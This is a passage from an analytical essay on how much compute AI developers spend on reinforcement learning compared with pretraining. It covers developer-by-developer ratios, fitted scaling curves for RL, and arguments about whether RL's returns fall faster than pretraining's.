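Cursor's ratios are the highest in the table. Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled RL 20 times further, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. Digital Applied, a marketing blog, says that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Post-training includes more than RL, but RL was probably most of it after a twentyfold increase. In that case, Composer 1, with a twentieth of the RL, had a ratio of at least about 0.05.

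Cursor reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into "additional training and RL". The other 15% presumably went into pretraining the base model, Kimi K2.5, which was done by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor doesn't name the unit, but FLOP seems most likely, since an outsider can estimate Moonshot's FLOP more easily than its GPU-hours.

On these numbers, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, but not all of it was RL. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes what came before RL for the previous model, which started from the same checkpoint of K2.5: a long round of next-token training on mostly code, a shorter round on longer sequences, and a little supervised fine-tuning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions continued pretraining for the new model too, without giving its size. The RL ratio depends heavily on that size, as three hypothetical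 splits show:

| Continued pretraining (share of total) | RL (share of total) | RL relative to Moonshot's pretraining | RL relative to all next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 5 | 3 |
| 35% | 50% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 25% | 1.7 | 0.33 |

RL used more compute than Moonshot's pretraining unless continued pretraining took up more than 70% of the total. Such a large share seems unlikely, given that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It's much less certain that RL used more than Moonshot's pretraining and Cursor's continued pretraining combined.

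### DeepSeek and Xiaomi

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an RL budget of over 10% of the cost of pretraining. The introduction gives the same figure for all post-training, so RL alone might be slightly below 10%. If the baseline is DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, 10% is about 270,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $530,000. That would be 2.7 times what R1-Zero used eleven months earlier.

*MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) covers two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and is rare in giving the cost of RL in dollars. RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for Flash. The paper doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but it can be roughly estimated. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, this would take 6.1 million H800-hours, or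 $12 million at $2 an hour, so the ratio of RL cost to pretraining cost is about 0.2. For Flash, with 15 billion active parameters and 48 trillion tokens, the same method gives $7 million and a ratio of 0.13. Xiaomi may have used newer chips or paid a different price, and if pretraining cost half as much, both ratios would double.

Pro's ratio of RL to pretraining is lower in FLOP than in dollars. Training accounted for 43.5% of the RL cost, generating rollouts for 43.8%, and grading by AI agents for 12.7%. If the training part ran about as efficiently as pretraining, it used 9% as many FLOP as pretraining did. Generation would add about a third of that, for a total ratio of roughly 0.12, excluding grading.

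Even so, this is a lot of RL by early 2025 standards. Each of Xiaomi's training steps used about 25,000 rollouts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4-reasoning's whole RL run used 460 million tokens.

### What the ratio leaves out

For some models, it isn't clear what the ratio should include. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with RL, in domains such as mathematics and programming, and then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This distillation entirely replaced the RL stage that DeepSeek's previous model went through after learning from specialists.

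Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, RL takes 3 units for each of ten specialists, and distilling them into a student model takes 5. Strictly read, the student's ratio of RL to pretraining compute is zero because it had no RL, but DeepSeek would have used 30 units on RL, a ratio of 0.3. The distillation also involves generating rollouts on a large scale.

Some of the earlier figures omit RL in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.2% of its pretraining, but that excludes the RL used to train the R1-series models from which it learned its reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's tiny ratio likewise excludes the RL used to train o3-mini, whose solutions it learned from.

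RL's share of compute also looks smaller than it is when several models share a base. If OpenAI really built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, it pretrained that model only once, but each model's ratio of RL to pretraining compute counts the pretraining in full. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and three successive RL runs took 5, 50 and 100. No single run used more compute than pretraining, but the company used 155 units on RL in total. Cursor is an extreme case. Moonshot had already pretrained K2.5, so practically all the compute Cursor needed was for additional training. If every company that builds on K2.5 included Moonshot's pretraining in its own total, the same compute would be counted many times.

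The ratio of post-training to pretraining can rise without any extra RL. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 gives the example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If new post-training methods achieve the same performance with $20 million of pretraining, the ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.1, while total spending falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI applied more post-training to a smaller model.

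RL's share of compute can also fall while the amount of compute it uses grows. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch, with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If the compute for RL and other additional training grew fivefold, their share would fall from 85% to about 43%. The total compute each developer uses for RL in a year, including specialists and abandoned runs, would be a better measure of demand, but none of the developers in the table publishes it.

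### How two forecasts turned out

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. Epoch estimated that R1's RL training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 170 times less than the 10²⁶ it used as a lower bound for the largest runs. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about eleven months. Epoch probably overestimated R1's compute, but this hardly affects the forecast, because starting from R1-Zero's roughly 10²³ FLOP would add only about four months. After catching up, RL compute could grow only about as fast as total training compute.

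If the livestream slide means what it seems to, xAI reached parity two months after the forecast. In 2026, Cursor used more compute on additional training than Moonshot had used to pretrain its base model, K2.5, but on a much smaller scale. If Moonshot pretrained K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, as Xiaomi and DeepSeek did for their large models, pretraining took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's additional training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The additional training was a third of Epoch's figure for the frontier in 2025, and some of it wasn't RL.

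Other developers were much slower. DeepSeek's ratio roughly tripled in eleven months, whereas tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it by more than 500. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel thought that Google's post-training compute was still small compared with other laboratories', even after an increase for Gemini 3, and that most Chinese developers were at an early stage. Xiaomi's ratio was probably still well below 1 in October 2026. The forecast seems right for a few developers and too fast for the rest, though OpenAI and Anthropic could have reached parity without disclosing it.

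In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to scale this up to "hundreds of millions and billions". His description of spending at the time was about right, since R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $200,000 at $2 an hour.

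Grok 4 is the best candidate for a model whose RL cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If half of those hours went to RL, the RL cost about $245 million and would have occupied the whole 200,000-GPU cluster for 26 days. The budgets disclosed by Chinese developers are around a hundred times smaller, even in late 2026. No published figure for a single run comes close to a billion dollars, although Amodei may have meant a company's total spending on RL.

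### Final runs and research compute

These ratios all describe final training runs (or, for DeepSeek's specialists, runs that feed directly into one). Most research compute goes to other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, including both pretraining and post-training, with total spending on research compute:

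| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market listing documents. The cost of their final runs is much less certain, because Denain and Wu mostly converted estimated FLOP into dollars using assumed chip speeds and prices. MiniMax's percentage also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' training runs lowers it to 12.2%, which is probably too low, since the research total still includes the work on Hailuo. Even so, the Olmo 3 family had a similar split, with 18% of GPU-hours going to final runs.

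These are percentages of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger percentage of the arithmetic than of the spending.

If half of OpenAI's final-run compute had gone to RL, RL would have used only about 5% of the company's research compute in those runs. But RL also needs experiments to find which problems and rewards work, and Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that these could use far more compute than the main run. OpenAI hasn't said how it splits the rest of its research compute between RL and pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025.

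## How performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute

Researchers mostly fit one of two curves to RL runs. One flattens towards a ceiling, and the other adds the same amount of performance with every doubling of compute. A developer whose model is close to a ceiling has little reason to buy more compute for it, but many runs are too short to show which curve fits better.

### The saturating curve and the log-linear law

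Khatri and colleagues measure performance by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training. They fit this curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

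The log-linear law is simpler:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/Cref)

Here b is the slope, and Cref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting pass rate.

The saturating curve in the example below uses A = 0.61 and B = 2, which are close to the values for ScaleRL. The other two values, R₀ = 0.25 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours, are invented. The last column extends the straight line through the first three points.

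| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Gain from the last doubling | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 8,000 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.86 |

At 4,000 hours, for instance, Cmid/C is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the gain is 0.36/1.25 = 0.29 and the pass rate is 0.54. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 hours adds 11 percentage points, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 adds less than half a point for eight times as many extra hours.

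The log-linear law can't hold forever either, since this line would pass 100% just before 80,000 hours, but its supporters only need it to hold over the range developers can afford. Some researchers fit another saturating curve, a single exponential, which *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives from a simplified model of the training dynamics.

### The 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how RL scales and whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They held out 1,000 of their 53,000 mathematics problems and had the model attempt each held-out problem 16 times every 100 steps. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and follows the curve less reliably.

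Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the second half of the run and gave a performance ceiling of 0.645. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a fit to the first 16,000 hours also predicted performance well up to 45,000 hours.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because there was little left to predict. The constants reported for the 8B model's run (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Another kind of curve could still have predicted the result badly. A power law, which pretraining researchers usually use, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same part of the run and 0.74 when the first 5,000 hours were left out. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both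 times.

The method also requires the run to stay stable, and many runs don't. When Khatri and colleagues tried DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. In their experience, once the limit cut off 10–15% of rollouts, performance usually fell and didn't recover. A curve fitted to the stable part of such a run would not predict the collapse.

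Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the 8B model's RL compute, and Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.71. That comparison leaves out pretraining, which presumably took more compute for Scout.

### What moves the ceiling and what only changes the speed

A change to an RL run can raise A, so that the model ends up better, or it can raise B or lower Cmid, so that the model gets there with less compute. Here are some of the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted:

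| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 rollouts per step, up to 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per rollout | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
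| Mathematics and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

The ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way across three repeats of the standard run, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

Longer rollouts and larger batches both raise the performance ceiling, but the model then needs over four times as much compute to make half of its gain. If the starting pass rate is 0.25, the fitted curve for 32,000-token rollouts overtakes the standard one only at about 37,000 GPU-hours. A developer with 10,000 GPU-hours would do much better with shorter rollouts. As compute gets cheaper, the slower settings become worth using, but only for a developer that buys more compute than before.

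Batch size also affected how well the training carried over to other tests. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

The evidence on the recipe itself is more complicated. Khatri and colleagues first started from a basic GRPO-like recipe and changed one thing at a time, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the ceiling a lot:

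- Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Generators and trainers run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and this distorts the correction for stale rollouts. Higher precision makes the discrepancy smaller.
- Replacing DAPO's loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, with either of two newer ones (CISPO and GSPO) also raised it by a large margin.

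How the program averages over tokens and normalizes advantages mostly affected speed. The paper's summary describes the choice of problems the same way, although in one experiment, removing problems that the model had nearly mastered also raised the fitted ceiling.

They then started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings were within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so if Cmid stayed the same, reaching 95% of the possible gain would take about 22% more compute. Undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model but hurt Scout.

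So the same change can raise one recipe's ceiling without changing another's. The low ceilings in the first set of tests probably came partly from instability, which several fixes can cure. That makes it risky to treat any one recipe's ceiling as a limit on what RL can do, even for one model and one set of problems.

### How many rollouts per problem

Khatri and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, keeping the total per step fixed, and found little effect. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a large effect when they tested a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s.

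They measure compute in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps

With 32 problems per step, a budget of 1.64 million rollouts allows 6,400 steps at 8 rollouts per problem, or 100 steps at 512. Using more rollouts per problem therefore means the model is updated fewer times, with more evidence behind each update.

With more rollouts per problem, performance rose more slowly but kept rising for longer, so the best number of rollouts increased with the compute budget. On easy problems, which the starting model solved in 30–60% of attempts, the best number rose to 512, and much larger numbers gave no further improvement.

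On a hard set, where the starting model succeeded in at most about 6% of attempts, the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off earlier, and 512 rollouts gave worse final results. Smaller groups leave more compute for extra updates on the problems the model can sometimes solve. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 rollouts have a 1.6% chance of including a success and 512 have a 40% chance, but the model learns nothing from most of those 512 rollouts.

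On the easy problems, the extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, so that all four attempts succeeded more often, while on the hard problems they mainly increased how often at least one of four succeeded.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues think more rollouts help partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. During training, the pass rate on some problems in the easy set fell from at least 30% to near zero. Larger groups of rollouts spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

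The best number of rollouts levels off at a point that depends on the model and the training problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, it leveled off at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting, where performance on the held-out problems gets worse as training continues. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that some limit is inevitable with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

Each setting therefore has its own saturating curve. A developer with a growing budget can move from one setting to the next, so the best achievable performance keeps rising after the curve for any single setting has flattened, although it too flattens eventually. Plotting one recipe's performance against compute tends to understate what a larger budget could achieve.

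Runs with the same total compute can also use different shares of it for grading. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared small runs with about the same total FLOP. When a simple program did the grading, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute for updating the model. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, the figure was about 44%, because the grader used part of the compute. It isn't clear that this difference matters much for the final model, since the best accuracy under each grading system ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test questions, which is within sampling error.

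### Larger models and the rate of failure

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at a much wider range of model sizes. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law concerns the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

log L = −k log C + E

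E is a constant for each model, and k is the model's learning efficiency. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8 and the model starts with a 60% failure rate, three tenfold increases would bring the rate down to 48%, 38% and 31%. The gain from each increase shrinks from 12 points to about 8, which is slightly worse than log-linear but far better than the flat end of a saturating curve. The only ceiling in the formula is a pass rate of 100%.

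Larger models learned more efficiently, up to a point. Tan and colleagues model this as

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

so that a model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, one with three times as many has three quarters, and one with nine times as many has 90%. In their experiments, most of the improvement had come by 32 billion parameters. For small compute budgets the 32-billion-parameter model actually did better than the 72-billion one, since each step was cheaper and it could take more of them.

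The law fits very well. Constants from the smaller models predicted the efficiency of the largest, and the same formula worked for Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

I wouldn't count this as strong evidence against lower ceilings, however.

Tan and colleagues say the straight line applies to the phase of rapid improvement, where a saturating curve is also nearly straight. They sorted the problems from easy to hard, so the later compute was used on harder problems than the earlier compute.

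When the total amount of training was fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, although repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. A developer can therefore increase RL compute for a while without finding new problems. The gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on code and science questions hardly changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

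### Where the two laws part

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) contains the most prominent log-linear result from a large developer. It reports log-linear growth on the training problems in both pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) and pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 does). Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta plots performance against the number of training steps and gives no compute figures, so the chart doesn't show how much compute an extra point takes.

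Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

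Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear law and the saturating curve were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, but that law increasingly overestimated the scores of the run with added programming. The saturating curve was more accurate for that run on mathematics and planning tests and on the overall average.

The reason for the early agreement is in the slope of the saturating curve. On a logarithmic axis, the slope is

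(A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the possible gain that the model has already made. The last factor is 0.25 when q is a half, and still 0.21 when q is 30% or 70%, so the middle of the curve is almost straight. It drops to 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%. With B = 2, the nearly straight part covers only a 2.3-fold increase in compute, but with B = 1 it covers a 5.4-fold increase, and noise in the scores can hide the bend for longer.

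The run whose curve bent had also learned faster. At step 200 it scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 33.1% for the run whose curve stayed straight. It may have reached the flatter part of its curve sooner, in which case the other run's curve would bend later, but another 150 steps are too few to tell.

Ceilings estimated from short runs are especially unreliable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted the saturating curve twice to the same scores, measuring compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps:

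| Run and test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling fitted with GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics only, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| With programming, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| With programming, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, changing the unit changes the fitted ceiling by more than ten points. One of the AIME ceilings is below a score the model had already reached, and the 100% ceiling for MATH500 is the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so it uses the log-linear law as a local approximation.

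The two sets of fits also help interpret Meta's chart. Each step took more GPU time as the rollouts became longer, so GPU-hours grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.4. The line was still straight when plotted against GPU-hours, but less steep than when plotted against steps. For the run with programming, a tenfold increase in steps raised the AIME 2024 score by about 31 points, while a tenfold increase in GPU-hours raised it by about 22. Something similar could be true of Muse Spark, although Meta penalized long reasoning, which shortened the model's answers for part of the training.

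### A ceiling for one model and one set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues state their law for a fixed model and fixed training data. A ceiling makes sense under those conditions, because once the model can reliably solve the problems it is able to learn, most groups of rollouts no longer improve it.

A developer can change those conditions by using a larger model or allowing longer rollouts. Either change will occasionally let the model solve some of the problems previously out of reach, and RL can then reinforce those successes. New problems of suitable difficulty also help, if the developer can find them.

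Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of training steps for a model with 35 billion active parameters, but the team changed the training setup considerably along the way. They raised the maximum output from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 by repeated doubling. They drew on over 5 million problems and kept only those that the current model solved in 10–80% of attempts. To avoid wasting compute on unsuitable problems, they first had the model attempt each one 16 times, and continued to the full 128 attempts only if the early results looked suitable.

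The team also replaced the model when training collapsed or a better base model became available. Each time, they fine-tuned a fresh starting model on about a million successful rollouts from the earlier training and continued RL from there. The resulting curve combines several models and settings, each of which may have had its own ceiling. It is good evidence that a developer can keep improving performance by changing the model and settings, but it does little to show that a fixed model's performance rises log-linearly with RL compute.

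According to Khatri and colleagues' fitted curve, doubling the 8B model's run from 100,000 to 200,000 GPU-hours would raise its pass rate by at most one percentage point. Scout, a larger model, reaches a pass rate of about 0.70 in 50,000 GPU-hours, roughly six points higher than the 8B model would reach at any budget. A developer near the 8B model's ceiling would still want to buy compute, but would use part of it to pretrain the larger model.

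## Whether reinforcement learning's returns fall faster than pretraining's

A developer with spare compute can use it for more RL or for a better base model, and the right choice depends on how much each improves performance. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes the best-known case that RL gives much lower returns. Ord estimates that RL compute has to grow a millionfold to match what pretraining gains from a hundredfold increase. His estimate combines two conversion rates, one between RL and inference compute and one between inference and pretraining compute, with much better evidence for the first.

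### RL compute against inference compute

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both have logarithmic axes that cover about a hundredfold range. Ord reads off these changes:

- With 100 times more RL compute, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66%.
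- With 100 times more inference compute, it rises from about 20% to 80%.

The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, and Ord takes the RL line to be half as steep as the inference line. If so, the same improvement requires twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, a factor of 100, so it would take four in RL compute, a factor of 10,000.

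The exact factor depends on how one measures improvement. RL gained 33 percentage points, a little over half of the 60 gained from inference compute, and a 60-point rise from RL would take about 4,300 times more compute. The odds of success are arguably a better measure, because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. RL raised the odds from about 0.5 to 2 (a factor of 4), while inference compute raised them from 0.25 to 4 (a factor of 16). Since 16 is 4 squared, RL again needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute, which gives almost exactly Ord's figure of 10,000.

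Ord checked the rule against later models. In OpenAI's chart for the o3 launch, which covers both o1 and o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, close to the predicted slope. The rule also implies that ten times more RL compute should improve performance about as much as three times more inference compute. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times o1's RL compute, and o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. Some of that gain may have come from better data or methods, in which case the return on RL compute itself was even lower.

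The check on GPT-5 adds little evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL the model had. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens to get the same scores on SWE-bench (software repairs) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but almost any result would fit some amount of RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts and that the slopes are based on few data points. The November 2025 version of Ord's paper had already dealt with most of the problem about the axes. It reproduces a later OpenAI chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range, and calculating a slope doesn't require absolute amounts. The shortage of data is a real weakness, since all the RL curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.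 Ord argues that rival models are about as good as OpenAI's, so their developers probably aren't getting much better returns, but rivals could have reached similar performance with quite different amounts of compute.

Epoch also argues that RL methods have improved since o1 and o3. It cites a comparison in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much lower compute. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at first, so the company had little reason to use it efficiently. Better and more varied tasks have probably helped since.

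Some methods improve performance without raising the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. SURGE, presented in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), may be one of them. It produces a new model from two saved versions of a model in a finished RL run. For a DeepSeek model, this raised the best AIME 2024 score from 50.8% to 54.2%, with 3% fewer tokens than the stronger saved version. At Ord's rate of about 15 points per tenfold increase, that gain would otherwise take roughly 1.7 times as much RL compute, but SURGE requires no further training.

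### Inference compute against pretraining compute

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord relies on two earlier estimates, by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023, that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step. RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so it has to grow about a million-fold.

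Ord calls this an educated guess. Jones's estimate comes from programs that play board games, and it isn't obvious that the same rate holds for language models. The result is also very sensitive to both rates, because they multiply in the exponent. If each tenfold increase in pretraining is worth *a* tenfold increases in inference compute, and each of those is worth *b* tenfold increases in RL, then RL has to grow by 100 to the power *ab* to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining:

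| *a* | *b* | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000,000 (Ord's estimate) |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

If better methods doubled the slope of RL, *b* would fall to 1 and the millionfold figure would become a thousandfold. The evidence doesn't rule that out. It makes it fairly likely that RL's returns were worse than pretraining's for the early OpenAI models, but doesn't show by how much.

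Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sees less of a difference. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on a wide variety of RL tasks, and called this "the same scaling" as in pretraining. But he gave no numbers, and the gain from each tenfold increase in training could still differ greatly between the two.

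### The end of cheap increases

Ord's explanation for why RL has been such a good deal so far doesn't depend on these exchange rates. RL started from a tiny base, so the early tenfold increases hardly affected the total cost of training. The calculation below sets pretraining compute at 1 and holds it fixed:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
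| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

With log-linear returns, every row adds the same improvement. Until RL compute reaches parity with pretraining, each improvement requires less than a doubling of total training compute. The first tenfold increase in RL compute beyond parity multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

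Developers that use less compute for RL than for pretraining can still scale up RL without raising their total training cost proportionally. Xiaomi's larger model used about a fifth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so ten times more RL would raise its total training cost only 2.5-fold. Ord's view of how much further the leading developers could scale RL also changed slightly. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of his argument, published in October 2025, allowed for another tenfold increase in RL before the end of "cheap RL-scaling". The November paper allowed for a further 10- or 100-fold increase.

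### Longer answers and their cost

Much of the performance gain from RL comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built from. RL improved performance somewhat at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from teaching the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. The developer pays for RL training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

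Epoch AI agrees that the gains from RL mostly come with longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding inference compute is often cheaper than doing more RL. But RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, so the gain on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute.

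Epoch's main disagreement is about how long the extra cost lasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range for benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

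Part of the fall may be an artifact of the benchmarks. Small models that learn from larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch acknowledges. Even if the trend is accurate, it covers only the price of a capability that already exists. The next improvement at the frontier could still require as large an increase in RL and inference compute as Ord estimates.

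Inference costs can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, suggests measuring the cost of the AI's work as a fraction of what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour, $100 job for $5, and its successor does a ten-hour, $1,000 job for $50. Inference compute per task rises tenfold, but the AI still costs 5% of the human price. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but he illustrates the idea with invented data.

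Ord replied with real cost curves from the evaluation organisation METR. The curves for o1 and o3 cross, so o3 is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what a model had achieved when cut off early, and that a model that knew it had a small budget might work differently and do better. Ord accepted this, so the METR data don't settle whether more RL makes a model cheaper at every task length.

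### How much information a reward carries

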